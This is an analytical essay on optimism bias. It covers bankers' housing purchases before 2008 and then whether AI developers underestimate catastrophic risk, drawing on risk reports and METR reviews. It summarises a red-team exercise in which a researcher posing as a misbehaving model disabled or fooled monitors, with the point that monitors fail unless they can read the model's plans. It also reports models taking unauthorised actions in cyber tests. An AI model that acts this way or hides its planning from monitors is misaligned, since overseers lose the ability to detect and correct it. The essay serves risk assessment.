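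The measure is even less suited to beliefs about catastrophe. An option cannot be worth less than zero, so its holder loses no more on it if the company causes a disaster than if the share price falls below the fixed price. A chief executive could judge the risk of disaster accurately and still keep the options because he expects the company to do well otherwise. The outcomes that Hirshleifer and colleagues studied also don't show whether a company took on a small risk of a very large loss, because patent counts include only successes and volatility reflects gains and losses alike.

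### What bankers did with their own homes

Before 2008, banks bundled mortgages into securities and sold them to investors, which helped inflate house prices. After the crash, many people suspected that the bankers involved had known what was coming. Public statements are weak evidence of what they expected. In August 2007, Joseph Cassano of the insurer AIG told investors that he could hardly imagine a realistic scenario in which the company lost even a dollar on certain mortgage deals. He may have believed it, but he also had reason to reassure investors. Lawsuits later turned up emails in which bankers called mortgage securities garbage, although these may not be typical.

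*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) looked instead at whether these bankers bought homes for themselves. Such purchases are evidence of belief because someone who buys at the top of a bubble loses their own money, whereas someone who misleads investors may earn a bonus. The managers in the study paid an average of about $762,000 for a home, and the typical buyer borrowed about 80% of the price, which implies a deposit of about $152,000. House prices across 20 large American metropolitan areas later fell by more than 30%. A 30% fall would cost this buyer about $229,000, more than the deposit. Shares in an employer are weaker evidence of belief, because people, including AI company employees, may hold them out of loyalty.

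Cheng and colleagues chose 400 mid-level managers who worked on mortgage securities from the 1,760 people registered for a 2006 industry conference in Las Vegas, and used public records to trace the managers' homes. They compared the managers with 400 analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders, and with 400 lawyers of similar age and location who did not specialise in property. If the managers knew that a crash was likely, they should have sold homes before it, or at least avoided buying more.

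| Group | Second homes and moves to costlier homes per 100 owners, 2005 | Homes sold without replacement per 100 owners, 2005 | Portfolio return, 2000–2010 | Portfolio return, end of 2006 to end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securitisation managers | 12.1 | 2.4 | 32.8% | −7.4% |
| Equity analysts | 7.0 | 4.4 | 34.9% | −4.6% |
| Lawyers | 8.2 | 6.0 | 35.7% | −8.1% |

The managers did neither, and in 2005, near the peak, they bought more and sold less than either comparison group. Cheng and colleagues calculated returns by valuing each home with local price indices and assuming everyone had enough cash to pay for later purchases. After adjusting for age, the managers' return over the whole period was 4.5 percentage points below the analysts'. About 2.7 points of this gap came from homes they bought and sold after the start of 2000, and the rest from homes they already owned.

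They were no more careful where the bubble was larger. House prices rose by more than 170% in Los Angeles between 2000 and 2006, compared with about 110% in New York. In 2004 and 2005, managers in Southern California made about 22 more of these purchases a year per 100 owners than analysts there did. In New York, the difference was about 5. The Southern California figure is based on only 52 people, so its exact size is unreliable.

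The managers' average income, as stated on mortgage applications, rose from $246,000 in 2000–2003 to $339,000 in 2004–2006, so large bonuses might explain the purchases. But a manager who expected a crash should also have expected the bonuses to stop, and so should have bought a home that was cheap for her current income. Instead, the average ratio of price to income rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4. In 2007 and 2008 the managers sold homes bought during the boom more often than the other groups did, especially if they had lost their jobs, which suggests they had overestimated how long their high incomes would last.

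The managers may instead have seen the danger but planned to leave their lenders with the loss. In some American states, a lender can take the home of a borrower who stops paying but cannot easily claim the borrower's other assets. Managers worried about a crash might have borrowed a larger share of the price or bought in those states. Cheng and colleagues found little sign that they did either.

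The differences among the managers suggest wishful thinking more strongly. The 161 who worked for issuers of the securities lost about 6 percentage points more from trading homes than the 239 who worked for investors. Managers at the firms whose shares did worst in the crisis lost nearly 7 points more than those at the firms whose shares did best. People whose income depended on selling mortgage securities had more reason to want house prices to keep rising. But they may have been optimists before they took the job, and Cheng and colleagues say their tests cannot identify the cause.

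The evidence that the managers lacked special insight is stronger than the evidence that they were unusually optimistic. They bought significantly more than the analysts in 2005, but after adjusting for age and whether people already owned several homes, the difference from the lawyers could be due to chance. The study could not establish whether anyone had bet against housing in other ways, though such bets were difficult and costly. It also does not show whether anyone could have recognised the bubble from the information available at the time. In a preliminary draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that property lawyers had done better with their homes than the managers, which suggests that some people with relevant knowledge were more careful or luckier.

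A private stake also reveals much less about a small risk than about a large one. If the buyer of the $762,000 home thought there was a 3% chance of losing $229,000, her expected loss would be about $6,900, or less than 1% of the price. She might well buy the home anyway, as she would if she thought the chance was zero. The managers' purchases are therefore good evidence that they did not expect a crash, but we cannot tell from those purchases whether the managers ignored a 3% risk of one.

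### Do people usually neglect rare losses?

Outside banking, people often worry too much about rare losses. In *The Psychology of Tail Events*, Barberis reviews research in which people overestimated how often rare causes of death occur. Many people also buy home or car insurance with a low deductible, the part of a claim that customers pay themselves, as if they were more likely to make a claim than they are. Investors demand high returns for holding shares, perhaps because they give too much weight to occasional crashes.

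Barberis suggests that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can remember examples. Plane crashes are vivid and get a lot of news coverage, so people overestimate how likely they are. Before 2008, few people could remember similar economic conditions leading quickly to a severe financial crisis, so they may have thought one very unlikely. This could explain, without wishful thinking, why the managers, analysts and lawyers all failed to get out of housing.

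Barberis notes that people may also ignore any event they consider unlikely enough. In a single decision, this could look exactly like a censored belief. A researcher could tell the two apart by offering a small chance of a large gain. Someone who disregards small probabilities would ignore a 1% chance of a jackpot as well as a 1% chance of disaster, while a wishful thinker would ignore only the disaster.

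Shares with a small chance of a very large gain tend to earn lower returns, so investors appear to pay too much for them. They may overestimate that chance, or they may know the odds and like the gamble anyway. Barberis describes research showing a stronger preference for such shares in Catholic parts of the United States than in Protestant ones, where churches are less tolerant of gambling. This suggests that investors like the gamble, because there is no obvious reason for Protestants to be better at estimating the odds. But Barberis says a direct answer would need reliable data on what investors believe.

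Because of that gap, nobody can say what share of skewed choices optimism explains. For rare gains, the lottery experiment and the racetrack data both suggest that people treat success as more likely than it is, and that this matters more than a love of risk. Some of this may be wishful belief, but neither study can distinguish wishful belief from a taste for long shots. For rare losses, there is much less reason to think optimism is the main cause. The bankers' housing decisions are consistent with optimism, particularly among those who sold the securities, but a simpler explanation for all three groups is that they had no recent crisis to remember.

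## Do frontier AI developers underestimate catastrophic risk?

A bias is a gap between a belief and the correct probability, and there is no agreed probability for an AI catastrophe. Estimating it from the outcomes of launches would take too long. If every launch carried the same risk, it would take about 147 launches in a row without a disaster for the evidence to favour a 1% risk per launch over a 3% risk by 20 to 1. Researchers can still compare developers' estimates with other people's and check developers' narrower claims, such as whether a safeguard was working.

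The few long-run probabilities of catastrophe that people at the companies have given are about as high as those of many outside experts. But in its narrower claims, Anthropic, the developer with the most evidence to examine, has made several mistakes that understated the danger. Outsiders have made at least one of the same mistakes, however, and independent reviewers have agreed with Anthropic that its current models carry a low risk of catastrophe.

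### What company leaders have said

The best-known figure comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as giving a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". He said this in 2025 or earlier, so he was not talking about Anthropic's 2026 models. The quotation gives no time frame and covers AI in general, whoever builds it.

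Scher and colleagues also quote Sam Altman of OpenAI, who called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Elon Musk of xAI, who called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". Neither quote contains a probability. Someone who thinks AI is the greatest threat to humanity could still put the chance that it causes extinction at 1%, if they think every other threat is smaller. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, so they had a reason to choose alarming quotes.

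Amodei has sounded calmer since. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) describes a September 2026 interview in which Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to this critic, Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he said that the "chance that things go wrong" is "not all that high".

This statement may be compatible with the earlier estimate of 10–25%, since some people would call 10% "not all that high", and Cooper was asking about extinction, which is a narrower event than a catastrophe for civilisation. In the same month, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quoted a top researcher at the company who gave a number for extinction, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns.

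### What outsiders estimate

In June 2026, Saeri, Graham and colleagues published the newest large survey of experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts anonymously rated 24 kinds of AI risk and gave their reasons, read one another's answers and could revise their own. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as global democratic collapse.

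The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, their average estimate was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). When they assumed that people would adopt practical safeguards, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

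These numbers are much higher than the roughly 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century that forecasters gave in an earlier tournament, which Saeri and colleagues cite. This is at least partly because the survey counts events far short of extinction as catastrophes, such as a cyberattack that cost $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equally severe, and that some experts may have concentrated on financial losses because those are easier to estimate. The categories also overlap, since an AI-designed bioweapon could belong to two of them, so adding the percentages together would double-count some events.

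| Who | Event | Time limit | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, 2025 or earlier | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None in the quote | 10–25% |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None in the quote | 20% |
| Researchers at top AI conferences, 2023 | "Extremely bad" outcome, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks | None in the question as quoted | 38% of respondents said at least 10% |
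| Delphi panel, late 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, from dangerous capabilities | Five years | 21.5% |
| Tournament forecasters | Human extinction from AI | This century | About 3% |

Amodei's range is in line with most of these estimates and well above the forecasters'. But the experts are an imperfect standard. Saeri and colleagues describe the answers as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. Some panellists may work for organisations with a commercial interest in AI, and others may have entered the field because they were already worried about AI. Reading one another's answers helps the experts correct misunderstandings, but it also makes their 272 opinions less independent.

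All of these estimates concern AI in general over years or decades. A developer deciding on a release needs to know the risk from one model, which can be far smaller. If 100 successive models shared a total risk of 10% equally and independently, each would carry a risk of about 0.11%, or about 0.29% if the total were 25%. If danger grows with capability, today's models would carry less than an equal share. Amodei would therefore not contradict himself by putting the long-run risk at 10–25% and approving a company document that calls the current model's risk low.

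### Anthropic's ratings of its own models

Anthropic has published such documents since 2025. In October of that year, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that a model the company had deployed as of that summer would act on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. The report rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

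Anthropic again rated misalignment risk "very low" in February 2026, but rated it "low" in August. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The August rating covered Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2, as of mid-July. Anthropic chose the higher rating while acknowledging that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

Neither rating is a probability. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August rating for misalignment rests on eight claims, with phrases such as "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Readers cannot tell from these whether "low" means one chance in a hundred or one in ten thousand. The rating also covers only certain kinds of harm, such as a model tampering with safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic assesses chemical and biological weapons separately.

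Much of the argument depends on the first claim, that the models are unlikely to be able to misbehave without anyone noticing. If they can't, seeing no sign of severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none. To take invented numbers, suppose there is a 3% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and that monitoring would catch 90% of such cases. If monitoring finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.3%. If monitoring would catch only 30% of cases, the chance falls only to 2.1%. A developer that assumed 90% when the true figure was 30% would therefore understate the risk by a factor of seven, even with no bias about the model itself.

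METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, reported in June that one of its researchers had spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model (METR, 2026). The researcher disabled or fooled Anthropic's existing monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the misbehavior almost immediately. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to beat the monitors. This is reassuring only as long as models have to plan where a monitor can read their plans.

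Anthropic lists four limitations of its argument, all of them ways the danger could be greater than it thinks. For instance, models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, or might realise more often that they are being tested. A developer that had completely censored these possibilities would have no reason to list them.

In other areas, the company had been too relaxed. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen what models are asked and what they produce. The company had failed to notice the gap for eleven months, during which it relied on a safeguard that was not fully working. This is the closest thing in this subject to a belief about risk that later proved wrong. When it published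 the August ratings, Anthropic had also not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 and the UK AI Security Institute.

### What METR made of the ratings

METR has reviewed several of these assessments and generally accepted Anthropic's conclusions while criticising the arguments for them. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research and development in any field was "very low". That rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

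A survey of 16 people is too small to rule out substantial disagreement. Even if all 16 had said that the model could not do a researcher's job, up to 17% of similar employees might have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence limit. METR also objected to the survey's wording and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no", and its argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before fully automating it.

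METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Bortolotti's point that an optimistically biased belief can be true applies here, because METR thinks Anthropic's conclusion is correct but that Anthropic's evidence could not support it.

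The August report received two reviews. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered the misalignment rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, says in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that they questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. Anthropic had the right to veto the review and redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

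The reviewers' agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only the evidence a company selected can find errors in its reasoning, but they can't easily discover what it left out. If wishful thinking had influenced which tests Anthropic ran or which results it considered important, the reviewers' conclusions would have reflected the same bias.

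METR had much better access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). From August to October, Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, a doubling of the pace of progress compared with before AI helped with research.

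### A public sentence and a private one

Anthropic gave two answers to the question of whether AI had doubled the pace of its research, one for the public and one in a version that METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the version METR read, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

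METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement accurately reported the central estimate, but it left out that the true figure might be above two, which a worried reader would most want to know.

The omission is weak evidence of what Anthropic believed. Its staff had written down the less comforting possibility, so they had not dismissed it. Someone with only the public report could easily misjudge their beliefs. Suppose the private wording meant a 40% chance that the factor was above two. A reader who took the public wording to mean there was no such chance would calculate a degree of optimism (α) of at least 40%, even though the staff might have had no bias.

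METR's own estimate came later and had a wide margin of error. Most of its team concluded that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main statistical analysis gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also attributed only about 80% of the increase to AI. If the threshold counts only the part that AI caused, a doubling becomes a factor of about 1.8, which would be below the threshold.

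Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence more firmly and thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's private estimate in August was closer to METR's later figure than Greenblatt's prediction was, so outsiders with no stake in Anthropic's releases had underestimated the change by more than the company had.

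It also isn't obvious which answer Anthropic would have wanted to believe. Crossing the threshold was a warning sign under its own safety policy, but an AI company's investors also hope for rapid progress. In informal polls in October, its employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since someone can write experiments 12 times faster and still spend most of the week waiting for results.

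Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. It adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

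### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

There is much less evidence about the other developers. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would escape their developers' control. Apart from exceptions noted in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, none of the four companies kept anything important to the report's conclusions from being published. But the pilot assessed what agents might do, and estimating a company's optimism also requires knowing what its staff thought they might do.

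Altman's remark about the greatest threat to humanity includes no number that could be compared with anyone else's, and the evidence here includes no similar remark from Google DeepMind's leaders. Anthropic's mistakes are better known partly because it has published long risk reports and let outsiders criticise them, so ranking developers by their known errors would penalise the one that discloses most. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, and would not have expected the company to disclose them all.

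### How optimistic would developers have to be?

Given a prior p, the formula α = (p − p′)/(1 − p′) converts a stated probability p′ into a degree of optimism α. The table applies it to some of the long-run estimates, treating them for now as if they all concerned the same event.

| Whose belief | Stated probability | Whose estimate serves as the prior | Prior | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, low end | 10% | Bengio | 20% | 11.1% |
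| Amodei, low end | 10% | Delphi panel | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| Amodei, high end | 25% | Delphi panel | 21.5% | None |
| Amodei, low end | 10% | Tournament forecasters | 3% | None |
| Tournament forecasters | 3% | Amodei, low end | 10% | 7.2% |
| Tournament forecasters | 3% | Amodei, high end | 25% | 22.7% |

Amodei can look optimistic or pessimistic, depending on which end of his range is used and whose estimate serves as the prior. If his own figures are the prior, the forecasters look optimistic, even though they have no AI model to release. The estimates also concern different events, and those differences could account for every gap in the table. The Delphi panel considered a much shorter period than Amodei did, which should lower its estimate, and a much milder kind of catastrophe, which should raise it.

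The larger values of α are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's published ratings. If Amodei had an α of 11% and his company judged each AI model with the same α, then in Burgh and Melo's model the company would treat any risk below 11% as impossible. But Bowman and colleagues called a very low risk "not fully negligible", which they could hardly have done if they believed that.

For single models, the only outside judgement comes from METR, which agreed with each of the ratings described above. This implies an α of about zero if METR and Anthropic meant the same probability by "low", but the word is vague enough to cover estimates that differ by a factor of ten. If METR meant 1% and Anthropic meant 0.1%, the implied α would be 0.9%.

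A developer could therefore be optimistic enough to make a bad release without these data revealing it. In the three-option example, an α of about 2.1% led the developer to choose the full release. If a developer with that α put the long-run risk at 10%, the evidence would warrant 11.9%. No survey of this kind could detect that difference, because the Delphi panel's confidence interval is almost ten percentage points wide. For a single model, the same α would cut the developer's estimate of a 3% risk to about 1%, but a company that writes "low" in both cases would hide the difference.

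### Mild bias, ordinary error or careful wording

The high risks that developers' leaders state publicly are strong evidence that they still believe a catastrophe is possible. An executive selling a product has little obvious reason to invent a 10% chance of disaster for civilisation, although critics sometimes suspect that such warnings advertise how powerful the product is. Anthropic's spending is further evidence. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says that the company has strong biological safeguards, which he calls commercially costly, because it saw concerning results in trials and blocked possible attempts at misuse. This is his own account, but a company that believed there was no danger would have no safety reason to pay for them.

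However, developers who believe that AI is dangerous in the long run can still be complacent about their current model. Similarly, a smoker can accept the statistics on lung cancer and still think that the next cigarette is harmless. That belief is easy to keep because it is nearly true of any single cigarette.

The errors on specific claims lean towards underestimating risk. Anthropic counted a missing survey response as a "no", overlooked the effects of partial automation and did not notice the gap in its classifier. Mowshowitz lists another example, from the critic Nathan Calvin. After incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the best explanation was a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals. It later retreated from that letter, and Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

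If each of these four errors had been equally likely to make the danger look larger or smaller, the chance that all four made it look smaller would be one in sixteen. This suggests a bias, but the four are not a fair sample, because METR and Calvin were looking for places where Anthropic had understated a risk, and companies seldom get critical reviews for overstating one. The raised misalignment rating in August is a counterexample.

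The four errors also have different likely causes. A miscounted answer and an unnoticed gap are mistakes that happen in any large organisation. Wishful thinking could still have contributed, because people check a result less carefully when they like it, as Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would predict. The letter to Congress may have reflected advocacy more than belief. The error about partial automation is the best candidate for a shared blind spot, since METR's own team was later surprised by how large the effect was.

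One could separate these explanations by looking at errors that nobody had set out to find. If Anthropic had recorded numerical forecasts about its models' abilities and safeguards before each test, ordinary error would produce both good and bad surprises, while optimism would produce mostly bad ones. Careful wording would make the private and published forecasts differ, as it did with the factor of two.

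### Are the founders too optimistic?

Critics of AI companies often say that the founders underestimate how hard it will be to make very capable AI safe. Scher and colleagues similarly write that developers are not on track to solve this problem before they build superintelligence. As evidence, they point out that users can still trick models into ignoring their restrictions, that models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts, and that nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its internal workings. They say their paper does not fully defend the claim that developers are not on track.

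This evidence shows that the problem is unsolved, which the founders generally admit. To show that they are overoptimistic, we would also need to know what they expect, such as how likely they think it is that the problem will be solved in time. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei, Altman and Musk to show that company leaders agree about the danger. The quotes are good evidence of that agreement, but they also make it harder to argue that these leaders don't see the risk.

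The result depends heavily on the critics' own prior. Scher and colleagues begin with a book by other writers who argue that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Someone who accepted that conclusion might put the risk at 90%. Amodei's highest figure, 25%, would then imply an α of 87%, and almost everyone in the surveys would also look like a severe wishful thinker. The calculation would then reflect only a disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

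So8res instead complains that Anthropic's behaviour does not make sense given what its leaders say they believe. If so, the problem is that the leaders do not act on their beliefs, and correcting their probabilities would not fix it. The Cooper interview is weak evidence about belief in any case, because a chief executive on television may avoid a question about extinction for many reasons.

A better argument for overoptimism comes from how people become founders. In Burgh and Melo's market-entry example, the firms with the highest α enter and more realistic firms stay out. People who thought AI too dangerous to build would mostly not have started companies to build it, so those who did may be more optimistic than equally well-informed people who stayed away. Amodei's estimate of 10–25% doesn't fit this well, because it is several times the forecasters' estimate. But founders could instead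 be unusually optimistic about the benefits. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases might accept a 25% chance of catastrophe without underestimating it, and their risk estimates would not reveal their optimism.

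## What besides optimism could explain developers' release decisions?

A developer who knows the odds exactly may still choose the full release in the three-option example. She might bear only part of the loss, expect a rival to take the same risk anyway, need a breakthrough to catch up, or gain personally from the launch. AI companies' decisions in 2026 fit these explanations at least as well as they fit optimism, although most of the best-documented decisions were more cautious than a full release.

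### What the companies did in 2026

In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing. SiliconANGLE reports that the model was the first that could find severe software vulnerabilities automatically and in large numbers, which is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and expected that keeping it low would require faster progress on safeguards.

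In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was keeping Model 2 internal but not slowing development broadly. It also reported that OpenAI was slowing down its Astra model because it might have critical cyber capabilities. Astra was public by 9 September, when Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) described steps by both companies to pause training while they investigated models that had taken unauthorised actions during cyber tests. OpenAI had nevertheless begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

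Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. According to TrustList's product listing, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Google first gave access to some cyber defenders and took part in the US government's voluntary testing of unreleased models. Thirteen days later, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. Consumers needed a subscription starting at $100 a month, as Keverenge (2026) notes in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*.

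| Date (2026) | Decision | Likely or stated reason | Variance compared with the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits access to Mythos Preview | Higher risk than earlier models, strong hacking ability | Lower than a full release, higher than holding back |
| August | Anthropic keeps Model 2 internal | Unclear | Lower than a release, higher than not using it |
| August | OpenAI slows Astra, then releases it by 9 September | Possible critical cyber capabilities | Lower during the delay, higher afterwards |
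| By 9 September | Anthropic and OpenAI take steps to pause training | Unauthorised actions during tests | Lower than carrying on |
| 28 October | Google limits Carbon to some cyber defenders | Cyber defence, government testing | Lower than an immediate wide release |
| 10 November | Google opens Carbon to paying users | Google had promised wider access as soon as possible | Higher than keeping the limit |

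The last column is a judgement, since no company published the range of outcomes it expected. It is least certain for Model 2. In its August report, Anthropic argues that outside use is less likely than internal use to cause catastrophic harm, at least from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. If so, keeping Model 2 internal removed the smaller part of that risk. Anthropic may also have given up little by not releasing it. Model 2 scored 162.79 on a general capability index, against 161.29 for Mythos 5, according to a social media user's figures repeated by 新智元.

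A short delay helps only if testers find problems before it ends. Suppose they take a month on average to find a dangerous flaw, with the same chance of finding it each day until they do. They would then catch about 35% of such flaws during thirteen days of limited access, and a 3% risk would still be about 2% when the wide release began.

### When someone else bears the loss

Under limited liability, a company's shareholders can lose what they invested but owe nothing more. If the developer's loss is capped at L, the full release is worth 7.48 − 0.03L to her on average. The staged release is still worth 4.75, provided L is at least 20. She therefore prefers the full release whenever L is below 91, even though she knows the chance of disaster is 3%.

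The developer ignores the size of the disaster, as a wishful thinker who has censored it would, but she still takes its probability into account. With a cap of 50, she would return to the staged release if the chance of disaster rose above about 5.3%.

The uncovered loss could be large. Anthropic warned in its share-sale filing that the insurance industry as a whole may lack "sufficient capacity" to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company went public on 19 November at a value of about $1.76 trillion, which soon fell closer to $1 trillion. If an accident killed a million people, the harm at $10 million per life would be $10 trillion, and shareholders could lose at most a tenth of that. In the example with a loss of 300, a tenth is 30, well below 91.

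*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash at $131 billion, enough to pay in full for a catastrophe that cost $100 billion. Limited liability therefore gives such a rich company little reason to neglect medium-sized disasters, though it could give a start-up with few assets a strong reason to do so.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which also weakens this explanation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its directors can therefore legally turn down a profitable release that endangers others. Limited liability also wouldn't protect shareholders from extinction, because they would die too.

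Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company wrote little in the filing about the risks to everyone else. One would expect this focus on investors from a firm that counts only its own losses, but also from one that cares deeply about other people, because a prospectus exists to warn investors.

### If a rival would do it anyway

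If the developer does not choose the full release, a rival may take the same 3% risk of −300. If the rival does so with probability q, the expected value of her staged release falls by 9q, to 4.75 − 9q. Her full release is still worth −1.52, assuming it displaces the rival's, so she prefers the full release once q exceeds 6.27/9, or about 70%.

The argument fails without that assumption. If the rival will launch whatever she does, its risk lowers the value of both her options equally, and the staged release remains the better choice. If her launch only halves the rival's chance of launching, she avoids an expected loss of at most 4.5, which is less than the 6.27 she gives up. A more reckless rival would strengthen the case for a full release. If the rival's release carried a 6% risk, she would prefer the full release once q passed about 35% if her launch prevented the rival's entirely, or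 about 70% if it only halved the rival's chance of launching.

There was little sign in 2026 that one company's release displaced another's. Google released Carbon two months after OpenAI released Astra. A company might still launch to keep its customers, but in the example that reason alone is not enough. Even if a rival took the whole +5 from the staged release, the decision-maker would expect −0.2 from staging, which is better than the −1.52 from launching.

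These motives can add up, though. If her loss is capped at 150, the full release is worth 2.98 to her, and her choice would change if the staged release lost her customers worth 1.8.

People inside the companies often mention competition. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September. Nolan reports his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first". Coxon was leaving in protest, but Samuel Marks, who stayed at Anthropic, where he leads a safety team, also attributed companies' behaviour to commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

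Calls for a joint slowdown fit this explanation best. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* (2026) notes that Dario Amodei and the leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development in September. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes Anthropic's support for a "lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to pace releases. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down alone. A developer who accepted the danger but feared losing the race would want everyone to slow down and would refuse to go first, whereas one who thought disaster impossible would have no safety reason to want a joint slowdown.

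Such calls are easy to make, however, and a company that is ahead could gain from rules that hold others back. A company's response to actual bills is better evidence. Lansing (2026) points out in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic opposed one California safety bill, SB 1047, and endorsed another, SB 53, which Lansing considers far weaker.

### Gambling to catch up

In some markets the best product gets nearly all the sales. Suppose a rival already has a model that scores 10, and a developer who beats that score wins an extra prize W. The staged release scores at most 5. The full release has a 10% chance of scoring 40, which adds 0.1W to its value, so the developer prefers it if W exceeds about 63. If the rival scores only 3, the staged release wins 99% of the time and the full release 97%, so a larger prize makes her more cautious.

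Anderson and Cabral found the same pattern in *Go for Broke or Play It Safe?* (2007), a model of two competitors who can choose the variance of their results but not the average. Patient competitors take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. When neither has much of a lead, both may take risks.

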